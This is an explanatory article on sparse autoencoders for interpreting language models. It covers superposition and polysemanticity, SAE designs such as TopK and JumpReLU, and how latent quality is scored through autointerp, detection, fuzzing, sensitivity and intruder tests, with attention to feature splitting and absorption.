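# Sparse autoencoders and polysemanticity: how their quality is measured and what neuron-level measures can show

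## What is polysemanticity, and how is a sparse autoencoder supposed to remedy it?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to re-express the internal activity of a larger network, usually a language model, in units that each respond to one concept. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain trained networks by breaking them into parts that people can understand. The most obvious part to start with is the neuron, a unit that applies a simple function to a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs a number called its activation. The vector of these numbers for all the neurons in a layer is also called an activation.

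A language model would be much easier to interpret if every neuron stood for one concept, meaning some property of the input such as "French text" or "dog". Some neurons come close. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) reports neurons in the Pythia family of open language models that fire almost only on French, or on code in the Go programming language. A neuron that responds to a single concept is called monosemantic, and one that responds to several unrelated concepts is called polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a polysemantic neuron, in a small language model with 512 neurons, that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. Researchers disagree about how many neurons are polysemantic, but seeing such a neuron fire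 reveals little about the input, and any explanation of the model that relies on it is ambiguous as a result.

### Superposition

The usual explanation for polysemanticity is superposition, a previously loose idea that Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They assume that each concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, called a feature. When a concept is present, the activation vector moves along its direction, and when several are present, their contributions add up. A layer with m neurons can have at most m mutually perpendicular directions. The superposition hypothesis is that networks store more than m features by letting their directions overlap. This causes interference, because reading along one feature's direction also picks up part of every overlapping feature that is present. If features are sparse, meaning that each is absent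 on most inputs, overlapping features seldom occur together, so interference does little harm.

To test this, Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a vector x of artificial features into fewer dimensions and rebuild it as ReLU(WᵀWx + b). ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, and the columns of W are the feature directions. Because the researchers had made the features themselves, they could see which direction, if any, the network gave each one. When the features were always present, the network gave perpendicular directions to the most important ones and dropped the rest. As the features became sparser, the network kept more of them, at first in pairs pointing in opposite directions and later in more complicated arrangements. Without the ReLU, the network never kept these additional features.

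The nonlinearity matters even in the smallest possible case, two features in one dimension. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point one feature up and the other down. A linear readout recovers at most half the variance of each feature, however sparse they are, whereas a ReLU readout approaches perfect recovery as the features become rarer. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, have since proved upper and lower bounds on reconstruction loss in simple autoencoders of this kind. The bounds are tight when features are very sparse, and they support the original account.

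Evidence from real language models is less direct. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that detect two-word compounds such as "social security", where the pair means something neither word does alone. They found three neurons in one layer that all fire on "social security". Each also fires on much unrelated text, sometimes more strongly, but the sum of their activations separates the phrase almost perfectly from every other word combination they observed. We would expect this pattern from a feature in superposition, but it does not demonstrate that the layer holds more features than neurons. As Shi and colleagues note, the study did not attempt to demonstrate that.

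### Polysemanticity without superposition

Polysemanticity and superposition are different, though people often use the words interchangeably. Polysemanticity is an observation about how neurons respond, while superposition is a claim about feature directions and one hypothesis about what causes polysemanticity. If two features lie along the axes of two neurons, one on each, rotating both features by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both. The neurons are then polysemantic, but the feature directions are still perpendicular, and rotating them back separates the features completely. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition as feature directions that overlap but still allow a single decoder to recover each feature.

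Neurons can also become polysemantic by chance. Lecomte showed in *What Causes Polysemanticity* that random initial weights sometimes assign several features to one neuron and that training then strengthens the overlap, even when there are enough neurons for every feature to have its own.

Polysemanticity also has a less obvious cause. Bricken and colleagues tried to build models without superposition by forcing very few neurons to fire at a time, but the neurons stayed polysemantic. Their explanation is that a polysemantic neuron can give a lower loss than one that responds to a single feature. In their example, a neuron is either on or off, and four equally likely, mutually exclusive features A, B, C and D each call for a different next word. If the neuron fires only on A, the model is certain in a quarter of cases and guesses among three words in the rest, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3,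 about 0.82. If it fires on A or B, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69.

Some apparent polysemanticity may also come from the words themselves, since inputs that count as different concepts can share a word form. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy* (2026) identifies this confound in existing metrics. And a network could hold some information in a form other than directions.

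The remedy for polysemanticity depends on its cause. If the features are rotated relative to the neurons, a rotation is enough to recover them, and it needs no more units than there are neurons. In the four-feature case, the neuron's output is identical for A and B, so no method that uses only that output can tell them apart. SAEs are a remedy for superposition in particular. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained language model comes from superposition.

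### Three concepts in two neurons

Suppose an SAE has to recover three concepts from a layer with two neurons, whose activations may be negative. The concepts have features w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87), which are at 120 degrees to one another. All three concepts change the first neuron's activation, and two of them change the second's, so neither neuron corresponds to a single concept.

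The SAE adds three units, one per feature. Each unit takes the dot product of the activation vector with its own direction and applies a ReLU. An SAE's units are called latents to distinguish them from the features they are meant to find. The SAE rebuilds the activation vector by multiplying each latent's direction by its output and adding up the results.

| Concepts present | Neuron activations | Latent activations | Squared error of the rebuilt vector |
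|---|---|---|---|
| first | (1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| second | (−0.5, 0.87) | (0, 1, 0) | 0 |
| first and second | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.25 |
| all three | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |

When one concept is present, the latents recover it exactly. The overlap between any two directions is −0.5, so the other two latents receive negative inputs, which the ReLU sets to zero. When two concepts are present, the right latents fire, but interference from the other concept halves the strength of each. Doubling the outputs would correct this but make the output for a single concept too large.

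When two concepts are present, the layer still contains enough information to identify both. A slower algorithm that searched for the smallest non-negative combination of directions matching (0.5, 0.87) would correctly return (1, 1, 0). The half-strength reading comes from using a single pass. When all three concepts are present, their directions cancel and the layer is identical to one with no concepts present, so no method could recover them. The squared error is then zero, although every concept has gone undetected.

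This is why the method relies on sparsity. If each of three concepts appears independently on 1% of inputs, 99% of the inputs that contain any concept contain exactly one, so the latents are right nearly all the time. If each concept appears on half of inputs, that share falls to 43%.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Unlike the three directions in the example, the directions in a language model are unknown, so the SAE has to learn them from activations alone. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) argues that superposition is only useful when features are sparse, so it may be possible to find the features by looking for a set of directions that can rebuild each activation vector using only a few at a time. Mathematicians call this problem sparse dictionary learning, and the established algorithms for it search iteratively, like the slower one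 above. Bricken and colleagues chose the cruder autoencoder partly because it can handle very large datasets (they trained on 8 billion activation vectors). They also worried that a stronger algorithm might recover features that the model itself cannot access.

For an activation vector x, an SAE computes

z = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

Each row of the encoder matrix E is the direction that makes one latent fire. Multiplying E by x and adding the biases b gives the pre-activations. The nonlinearity σ sets most of these to zero, which leaves the latent activations z. Each column of the decoder matrix D is the direction that a latent adds to the rebuilt vector x̂ when it is active. If the method succeeds, these decoder directions are the model's features. The number of latents is the SAE's width, which is normally much larger than the number of neurons. Bricken and colleagues used between 512 and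 131,072 latents for 512 neurons.

In its original form, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

The reconstruction error is the squared difference, averaged over many inputs. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) divides it by the error from always guessing the average activation, so that 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than guessing the average. The other term, the L1 penalty, discourages activity. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that without this penalty, an SAE could rebuild its inputs without separating anything. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms.

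Researchers want to keep L0, the average number of latents active on an input, low. They penalise the sum of activations instead because a count changes in jumps and so provides no useful gradient for training. This penalty makes latents systematically underestimate their correct activations, an effect called shrinkage. Suppose a single latent has exactly the right direction and should output 1. If it outputs a, the loss is (1 − a)² + λa, which is smallest at a = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the trained latent outputs 0.9. Training could also reduce the penalty by shrinking the encoder weights and enlarging the decoder weights to match, which would change neither the reconstructed vector nor the number of active latents. To prevent this, researchers usually fix every decoder direction at length 1.

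Later designs control the number of active latents more directly. TopK, which Gao and colleagues adopted at OpenAI, keeps the k largest pre-activations on each input and sets the rest to zero. This removes the L1 penalty and the shrinkage it causes, and lets the researcher choose L0. But every input then gets the same number of active latents, regardless of how many concepts it contains. With k = 1, the three-latent SAE above would represent only one of the two concepts in a pair.

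*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) uses JumpReLU, which gives each latent a threshold θ. Pre-activations below θ become zero, and those above it pass through unchanged. This helps when a latent's pre-activation is small but positive even though its concept is absent. An ordinary ReLU lets these false alarms through, and lowering the bias to remove them also lowers the correct readings. A threshold removes the false alarms without lowering the readings above it. Training penalises L0 directly. A slight change in θ usually changes nothing on any one input, so the method estimates its effect on the average loss from inputs whose pre-activations lie close to θ. A threshold can also remove correct readings. In the example, θ = 0.6 would leave single concepts untouched but set both latents to zero whenever two concepts occurred together.

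All of these designs are prone to dead latents, which stop firing during training and contribute nothing afterwards. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not fired in 10 million tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). Without countermeasures, they saw up to 90% of latents die. They reduced this to 7% in an SAE with 16 million latents, trained on activations from GPT-4. To do so, they initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones miss. The total number of latents in an SAE therefore overstates how many are in use.

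### The measurement problem

L0 and reconstruction error are easy to compute, but lowering one tends to raise the other, so researchers usually compare designs by holding one fixed and measuring the other. By that test, the newer designs are clear improvements. On activations from Google's Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU reconstructed the vectors at least as accurately as TopK at the same L0. Yet when Rajamanoharan and colleagues had people and a language model examine randomly chosen latents, those from JumpReLU, TopK and an earlier design called Gated were about equally interpretable.

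Gao and colleagues observe that an SAE of unlimited width, with one latent active per input, could reconstruct everything perfectly by spreading latents densely over the whole space. Its scores would be ideal, but it would reveal no structure. The two-neuron layer allows a small version of this if every latent has a threshold of 0.6 and a fourth latent is added along w₁ + w₂. The SAE then reconstructs that pair of concepts exactly with one active latent instead of two, but the new latent stands for a combination. Real SAEs have related faults, including feature splitting (several narrow latents replace one broad one) and absorption (a general latent fails to activate on some inputs where a more specific one activates instead).

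Ideally, researchers would compare the latents with the model's true features. They can do this with artificial data, because they put the features there themselves, but nobody has a list of a language model's features, or even an agreed definition of a feature. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number that could be used the way test loss is used elsewhere in machine learning, and found nothing satisfactory. One candidate, based on the total information in the autoencoder and the data, could favour SAEs with hundreds of latents active at once. They instead read examples by hand, checked how often latents fired, measured reconstruction error, and used toy models with known answers.

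Inspection by hand also has limits, even for one neuron. Gurnee and colleagues thought their French neuron was monosemantic but stressed how hard this would be to prove. Proving it would require deciding what counts as French (the neuron also fires on French names in English text) and then searching billions of tokens for a rare second concept.

The quality of an SAE has to be judged indirectly. Some scores, like reconstruction error, apply to the whole SAE. Others, called neuron-level measures, are computed for a single neuron or latent. They include how well a written description predicts when the unit fires and how similar the inputs that activate it are. These measures address polysemanticity more directly, but a latent's score covers only what that latent has picked up, so an SAE could have perfectly monosemantic latents and still miss most of the model's features.

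## Are the units of a sparse autoencoder easier to explain than neurons?

SAEs became popular largely because two studies in late 2023 found their latents easier to explain than the model's own units. Bricken and colleagues relied first on a human rater because they trusted no metric more than human judgement. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* used language models to describe each unit and then test the description. Both approaches are neuron-level measures, and the second, which is automatic, has since become the usual way to score latents.

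### A blind rating

Bricken and colleagues compared the 512 neurons of their small language model with the latents of an SAE eight times as wide. Co-author Adam Jermyn rated a random selection of both without knowing which were which. For each unit, he looked at text that activated it and the next words it made more likely, formed a hypothesis about what it represented, and gave points as follows.

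| What the rater judged | Points |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the hypothesis | 0–3 |
| How well the activating words fit it | 0–5 |
| How well the words made more likely fit it | 0–3 |
| If some of those words did not fit, whether their effect was clearly different in size | 0–1 |
| How specific the hypothesis was | 0–3 |

The maximum score is 14, because a unit with a perfect fit on the third line cannot earn the point on the fourth. The researchers thought that earlier work, including their own, had focused too much on the strongest activations, so they divided each unit's activation range, from zero to its maximum, into 11 equal intervals and sampled from all of them. Jermyn scored 412 intervals from 162 units. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. The researchers considered anything above 8 quite interpretable, while a score of 0 meant that Jermyn could not even form a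 hypothesis about the unit.

That gap is very large, but it comes from one rater, who was also an author, and from a single-layer model. Blinding may also have been imperfect, because someone who knows both kinds of unit can probably often guess which one produced a tidy set of examples. The researchers also left out latents that fired extremely rarely, almost none of which they could interpret. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) also used blind ratings and had more raters, with five scoring 150 latents from one model and seven scoring 192 from another, but it compared two SAE designs and did not rate neurons.

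### Describing units automatically

Nobody can rate millions of latents by hand. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had already automated the job for neurons at OpenAI, and SAE researchers borrowed their method, usually called autointerp. In the version that *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* used, it works like this:

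1. Run the model on 50,000 passages of 64 tokens each, and record the unit's activation on every token, rescaled to a whole number from 0 to 10.
2. Take the 20 passages with the strongest activations, show five of them to GPT-4 together with the numbers, and ask for a short description of what makes the unit fire.
3. Give the description to a second model, GPT-3.5, and ask it to predict the unit's activation on each token of ten other passages, five with strong activations and five chosen at random. This step is called simulation.
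4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the true activations. This is the autointerp score. It is 1 if the two rise and fall in exact proportion and around 0 if the description is useless.

One latent, described as "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'", scored 0.55. Another, described as "actions performed by a subject or object", scored −0.11. The low score is unsurprising because that description fits most sentences.

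The study scored 150 units of each kind in the six-layer model Pythia-70M. Most of its results concern the residual stream, the vector that every layer reads from and adds to. The coordinates of this vector are not strictly neurons, and the researchers found them no more interpretable than random directions, so outscoring them proves little. Two established statistical methods were stronger baselines. Principal component analysis finds perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions along which the distribution of activations is as far as possible from a bell curve, which favours units that are usually quiet and occasionally very active. In the early layers, the latents scored well above all of these. By layer 4 they scored about the same as ICA, and in the last layer they had almost no advantage.

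Many latents were more interpretable than the actual neurons of the same layer, but many others never fired. In some SAEs with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half the latents were active enough to be scored.

The weak result in late layers may partly reflect the method, which describes a unit only by the text that activates it. Some units are easier to describe by their effect on the model's output. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a latent that makes Gemma 2 9B produce words about reputation, although no simple description covers the text that activates it. In the same paper, latents in Gemma's earliest layers scored lowest, and scores stayed level after the first few layers rather than falling with depth.

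Pythia SAEs with half as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions scored about as well as much wider ones, even though they reconstructed the activations less accurately. This matters more than the previous Pythia result for comparing one SAE with another.

Bricken and colleagues also ran autointerp, using Anthropic's model Claude as both describer and simulator. Claude made 540 predictions per unit on text from the whole range of activations, and latents again scored well above neurons. Claude then used the same descriptions to guess which next words each unit makes more likely. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, where chance was 50%. This is useful evidence because SAE training does not push a latent's effect on the output to match the text it fires on.

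### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation is expensive, and most of the work goes into predicting exact activation strengths. A latent is zero on nearly every token, so Paulo and colleagues argue that a description should above all distinguish text that activates the latent from text that does not. They replaced simulation with yes-or-no questions. In detection, a judge model reads the description and a few passages, and decides which passages contain at least one token that activates the latent. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are highlighted, and the judge decides whether they are the ones that activate the latent. With the open model Llama 3.1 70B as judge, scoring 100,000 latents costs about $590 by detection, $680 by fuzzing and $3,600 by the cheapest form of simulation.

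Suppose a latent has the description "mentions of dogs", and the judge sees ten passages that activate it and ten that do not.

| | Judge expects the latent to fire | Judge expects it to stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| Latent fires | 8 | 2 |
| Latent stays silent | 1 | 9 |

The judge classifies 17 of 20 passages correctly, so the detection score is 0.85, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Precision, the share of predicted firings that actually occur, is 8 out of 9. Recall, the share of actual firings that the judge predicts, is 8 out of 10.

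The errors are harder to interpret than the score. If both missed passages are about wolves, the description may be too narrow, or the latent may respond to two concepts. If the false alarm is about a poodle, the description may be too broad, or it may be accurate and the latent fails to fire on some dogs.

An equal mix of passages also makes the description look better than it would in use. Most latents fire on less than one token in a thousand. If this one fires in one passage out of 1,000 and the judge makes errors at the same rates as on the equal mix, the judge will wrongly flag about 100 of 1,000 ordinary passages and correctly flag at most one.

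Paulo and colleagues tested each unit on 100 passages of each kind and applied the same test to neurons. Neurons are active far more often than latents, which could put them at a disadvantage, so the researchers counted a neuron as active on a token only if it was among the 32 or 256 most active neurons on that token. The medians were as follows.

| Units | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, SAE with 131,000 latents | 0.76 | 0.74 |
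| Gemma 2 9B, SAE with 16,000 latents | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B, top 32 neurons | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 9B, top 256 neurons | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SAE with 262,000 latents | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, top 32 neurons | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, top 256 neurons | 0.54 | 0.53 |

Descriptions assigned at random score 0.51, so in Llama the typical neuron's own description is barely better than one assigned at random. Making neurons sparser closes only a small part of the gap between their scores and those of latents. These results are better evidence than either 2023 study that latents are easier to describe, because they cover larger models and partly correct for sparsity.

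To check the methods, people rated how well 81 of the descriptions fitted particular passages. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection. The methods can give very different scores for the same latent. One latent, described as firing on verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. In fuzzing, the judge saw a highlighted "is", which fits the description. But verbs like that are in almost every passage, so the description didn't help the judge decide which passages activate the latent, as detection requires. The researchers therefore recommend using more than one method.

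A description can also be poor despite a high simulation score. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) directly measured the precision and recall of descriptions for 300 GPT-2 XL neurons, chosen from the few whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8. They combined precision and recall into an F1 score, which is high only if both are high (the dog latent above scored 0.84). The average F1 score was between 0.56 and 0.73, depending on how many neurons they tested together. Descriptions paired with random neurons scored from 0.00 to 0.69. When the researchers intervened on the neurons, they found little or no sign that the model used them to represent the described concept.

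### What strong activations hide

Scores are inflated partly because the original method draws half its test passages from the unit's strongest activations. Suppose a neuron outputs 10 on the word "dog", which makes up 0.2% of tokens, and 2 on the word "tax", which makes up 10%. The description "dog" predicts 10 on "dog" and 0 everywhere else. Its correlation with the true activations is 0.59 over all the text, but 0.99 in a sample of five "dog" tokens and five others, one of them "tax". The score on the sample is nearly perfect even though the neuron fires on "tax" fifty times as often as on "dog".

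The choice of sample has a large effect. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) compared 17 metrics on GPT-2 XL in a setting where the correct concepts were known. Plain correlation ranked first, while correlation on a mixture of top and random examples ranked fifteenth.

The usual reason for using the mixture is that a small random sample may contain no strong activations, which would make the score mostly noise. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* therefore reports scores both for the mixture and for random passages alone. Scores were much lower on random passages alone, but latents still did better than the alternatives, especially in early layers. The mixture makes the descriptions look better than they are, but it does not seem to explain why latents scored higher.

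A neuron's strongest activations can mislead even when no second concept appears at weaker activations. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) collected the ten sentences that most strongly activated each of 25 neurons in the last layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. On questions from Quora, neuron 221 seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs. On sentences from Wikipedia, it seemed to respond to historical events, or to sentences that begin with a date. On novels, the top sentences were about people taking out documents, business cards and walkie-talkies. Across four datasets, the researchers found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

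Part of their explanation is that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction are likely to be similar, even if the direction doesn't represent a concept. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so changing the dataset changes which sentences are grouped together. Random directions produced the illusion as well as neurons did. Annotators agreed on a pattern in 82% of the sets of top sentences for random directions and 80% of those for neurons, compared with 14% of sets of randomly chosen sentences. A shared theme among a unit's top examples is therefore weak evidence that the unit represents a concept.

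The obvious remedy is to use varied text and sample from the whole range of activations, as Bricken and colleagues did, but this can make some explanations worse even as it improves others. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent that appears, from its top examples, to represent buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. Examples from the whole range show that it also fires on "buff" and on the television character Buffy, and the broader description raises its detection score from 0.74 to 0.93. Another latent's top examples are clearly about food, often leftovers, and the description based on them has a detection score of 0.89. With examples from the whole range, the describing model produced only a vague description about prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54. Over several hundred latents, the wider samples did slightly better, with a median fuzzing score of 0.77 against 0.73.

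Latents are also less specific at low activations. Bricken and colleagues studied a latent for Arabic script and found that 98% of the tokens are Arabic when it fires strongly, but only 25% are when it is barely active. They consider strong activations the most important to get right because these change the model's predictions more. That is reasonable if the aim is to understand the model's behaviour, but it does not show that the latent is monosemantic.

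### Inputs that a latent misses

Even a latent that fires only on dogs may miss some of them. The Arabic latent, for instance, does not fire on several occurrences of the prefix "al-", and a different Arabic latent fires on exactly those occurrences. Ordinary autointerp would seldom reveal this. The detection example included a poodle by luck, because if dogs appear in one passage out of 500, a random sample of 100 passages on which the latent does not fire will usually contain no dogs.

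*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) introduces a test for such gaps. It defines a latent's sensitivity as the probability that the latent fires on text similar to the text that already activates it. For each latent, Tian, Tian and Hu showed a language model 15 activating examples, asked it for ten new texts of the same kind, and counted how many of these activated the latent. They gave the model no description of the latent, so a bad description could not cause a low score.

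Most latents did well in an SAE with about a million latents, trained on the smaller Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 latents with autointerp scores of at least 0.9, 82 fired on half the new texts or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. The paper describes this as many interpretable latents with poor sensitivity, though 82 is only 6% of the group. The true share could be higher, because the researchers excluded 79% of the latents they sampled, which either fired too rarely to test or stopped firing when their own examples were cut short.

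The generated texts might have been bad imitations. To check, the researchers mixed 62 texts that had failed to activate their latents with real activating examples and unrelated texts. People then compared each text with the latent's known examples, without knowing where the text came from. They judged 79% of the failed texts and 83% of the real examples indistinguishable from the known ones. The gaps therefore seem real, at least in the sense that people cannot see what separates texts that activate a latent from texts that don't.

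Sensitivity had a correlation of only 0.24 with the autointerp score. The wider Gemma SAE in the table above had the higher detection score, but Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity falls as SAEs get wider, across seven designs. Feature splitting should produce both effects, since a narrow latent is easy to describe but leaves more of the concept to other latents. Two neuron-level measures can therefore rank the same pair of SAEs in opposite orders.

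### The describing model

An autointerp score also depends on the models that write and test the descriptions. OpenAI reported in 2023 that average scores for neurons rose with the ability of the describing model, and that GPT-4 still wrote worse descriptions than people did. The difference had narrowed by 2024, when Paulo and colleagues, using one judge for all descriptions, obtained median detection scores of 0.70 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.74 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.75 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.74 for people. On simulation, human descriptions still scored higher, at 0.36 against 0.30 for Claude's. Changing the judge had a similar effect, and the smallest model again gave the lowest scores.

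These differences are small compared with the gap between latents and neurons, which changing the model is unlikely to reverse. But they are as large as the differences between SAEs. Increasing the number of latents from 16,000 to 131,000 raised the median detection score by 0.04, as did replacing the 8-billion-parameter describer with the 70-billion-parameter one. Scores from two studies are therefore comparable only if both used the same models, prompts and sampling.

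The models that describe latents can still improve, so some latents that score badly today may only need a better description. *SAEExplainer* (2026) trained a model specifically to describe latents and tested its descriptions of 50 latents with three annotators. For each latent, the annotators used the description to pick which of two similar texts activated it, when only one did. They picked the right text 43.67 times out of 50 on average, more often than with descriptions from any other method tested.

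### Scoring without descriptions

Interpretability can also be measured without describing the latent. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, argue that a latent is interpretable if people can tell what activates it from what does not, even if they cannot put the difference into words. In their test, intruder detection, a person or a language model reads five short passages and tries to pick the one that does not activate the latent. The other four activate it to a similar degree. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

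The two authors did the task themselves for 105 latents from a small language model, SmolLM2, and found the intruder 64% of the time. They were right more than 80% of the time for a third of the latents, and less than 30% of the time for one in seven. Accuracy rose to 78% when the four passages came from the top tenth of the latent's activations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores ranked the latents in much the same order as the human scores (rank correlation 0.83). This agreement is closer than an earlier comparison found for description-based scores, though people and models did slightly different tasks in that comparison.

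Intruder detection removes the describing model but still needs a capable judge. In an earlier version of their paper, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that Llama 3.1 8B identified the intruder only 27% of the time, and its scores had a correlation of 0.64 with the human ones, compared with 0.84 for Claude. Another method takes much less compute and checks whether a small text-embedding model places the activating passages close together, but its correlation was only 0.48. Like ordinary autointerp, intruder detection doesn't measure how much of a concept a latent misses. The four non-intruder passages always come from text that activates the latent, so a dog latent that fails to activate on most mentions of dogs can still get a perfect score.

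A variant of the test gives more direct evidence about weak activations. All five passages activate the latent, but one does so much more weakly or strongly than the others. If a latent stood for a single concept that is either present or absent, strong and weak examples should look alike, and the judge should do no better than chance. Paulo and Belrose found that Llama 3.1 70B picked out one weak example among four strong ones 51% of the time. It did no better than chance at picking out one strong example among four weak ones, which should be equally easy if the latent tracked how much of a concept is present. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most of these latents are not both monosemantic and all-or-nothing.

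Outside language, the measures agree less. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that, for SAEs trained on vision models, the standard interpretability metrics did not correlate with one another or with an autointerp score based on image captions. A user study supported the caption-based score as a measure of how good people find an explanation. The choice of metric could therefore decide which vision SAE looks most interpretable.

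## Why can the sparse autoencoder that reconstructs best still mix concepts?

Researchers who propose a new kind of SAE usually lead with two scores for the whole SAE rather than neuron-level measures. One score measures how accurately the SAE reconstructs activations at a given L0, and the other measures how well the language model performs when the reconstruction replaces the original activation. Neither score requires a judge, but an SAE can improve both by mixing concepts.

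### The usual scorecard

To compare designs, researchers train several SAEs of each design at different values of L0 and plot reconstruction error against L0. The resulting curve is called the reconstruction-sparsity frontier, and the design with the lowest curve counts as the best. *AdaptiveK* (2025), for example, compares its own SAE with earlier ones on three such plots. They use squared error, the share of variance that the reconstruction leaves unexplained, and cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

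A low error does not guarantee that the reconstruction keeps what the model needs, because a small component of an activation can matter a lot to the output. Researchers therefore also run the model with x̂ in place of x and measure how much worse it predicts the next token. A common summary is the fraction of loss recovered:

(loss with zeros − loss with x̂) / (loss with zeros − ordinary loss)

"Loss with zeros" is the model's loss when zeros replace the activation. If the loss is 3.00 ordinarily, 3.18 with x̂ and 13.00 with zeros, the SAE recovers 98.2% of the loss.

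The SAE with 16 million latents that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4 also scored 98.2%, but they consider this number misleading. Replacing the residual stream with zeros damages the model so badly that even a poor reconstruction recovers most of the difference. They instead compared training compute, and found that a language model would need 10% of the compute used for GPT-4 to reach the same loss as GPT-4 with the SAE in place.

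A good result on these measures means that the latents together carry most of the information that the rest of the model uses. An SAE with clear latents but poor reconstruction explains only part of the model. The comparison is fairest between SAEs of equal width because, as Gao and colleagues point out, a wider SAE can reach a low error more easily.

But none of these numbers depends on what any single latent stands for. Error and downstream loss depend only on x̂, and L0 is just the number of active latents. Two SAEs that produce the same x̂ with the same number of active latents get the same scores, however differently they divide x̂ among those latents. Training optimises much the same quantities, so it will mix concepts wherever that lowers the error or the number of active latents.

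### Feature splitting and absorption

Feature splitting is the mildest case. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a latent for punctuation marks. In a wider SAE, separate latents for commas, periods and question marks may replace it. A comma takes two active latents if it is represented as "punctuation" plus "comma", but only one if the comma latent's decoder direction includes the punctuation direction. Each new latent is easy to understand, but no latent represents punctuation in general any more.

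Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied splitting using the first letter of a token, a concept whose correct answer is always known. They used Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on Gemma 2. In one of these SAEs, "starts with L" had split into one latent for lowercase "l" and another for uppercase "L". To detect such splits, they trained a probe (a simple classifier that reads a concept from activations or latents) on the best single latent for a letter, then on the best two, and so on. They counted a split if an extra latent raised the probe's F1 score by more than 0.03. They do not consider this kind of split much of a problem, because both latents are easy to find.

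Absorption is harder to notice. In the same collection, latent 6510 seems to stand for "starts with S" and detects such tokens with an F1 score of 0.81. It fires on most of them but not on "short", where latent 1085, which responds to variants of that word, fires instead. Latent 1085's decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a probe's direction for the letter S, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction.

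To check that the model relies on this component, Chanin and colleagues prompted the model to name the first letter of "short" and set latents to zero one at a time. Zeroing latent 1085 had by far the largest effect on the answer. The effect disappeared when they removed the probe's direction from the latent before zeroing it.

A toy model shows why training produces this pattern. The researchers generated data from four perpendicular features and trained an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. The researchers then made feature 1 appear only when feature 0 did, while keeping its frequency at 5% of inputs. Latent 0 no longer fired when feature 1 was present, and latent 1's decoder direction became a mixture of the two features. The other two latents stayed correct.

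Suppose a general feature g and a specific feature s are both present at strength 1. The correct SAE fires two latents at strength 1, for an L1 penalty of 2. The SAE with absorption fires one latent, with decoder direction (g + s)/√2, at strength √2, for an L1 penalty of about 1.41. Both reconstruct g + s exactly, but the SAE with absorption has a lower L0, so it scores better than the correct one on the usual measures.

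Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Their absorption rate is the fraction of tokens showing absorption among those whose letter a probe on the raw activations identifies correctly. A token shows absorption if none of the letter's own latents fire and one other latent both partly aligns with the probe's direction and has the dominant effect on the model's answer. The rate was higher in wider and sparser SAEs. It is probably an underestimate, because it misses cases where several latents share the absorbed feature or where the letter's own latent still fires weakly.

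Absorption, like feature splitting, would help explain why the average sensitivity of latents falls as SAEs get wider.

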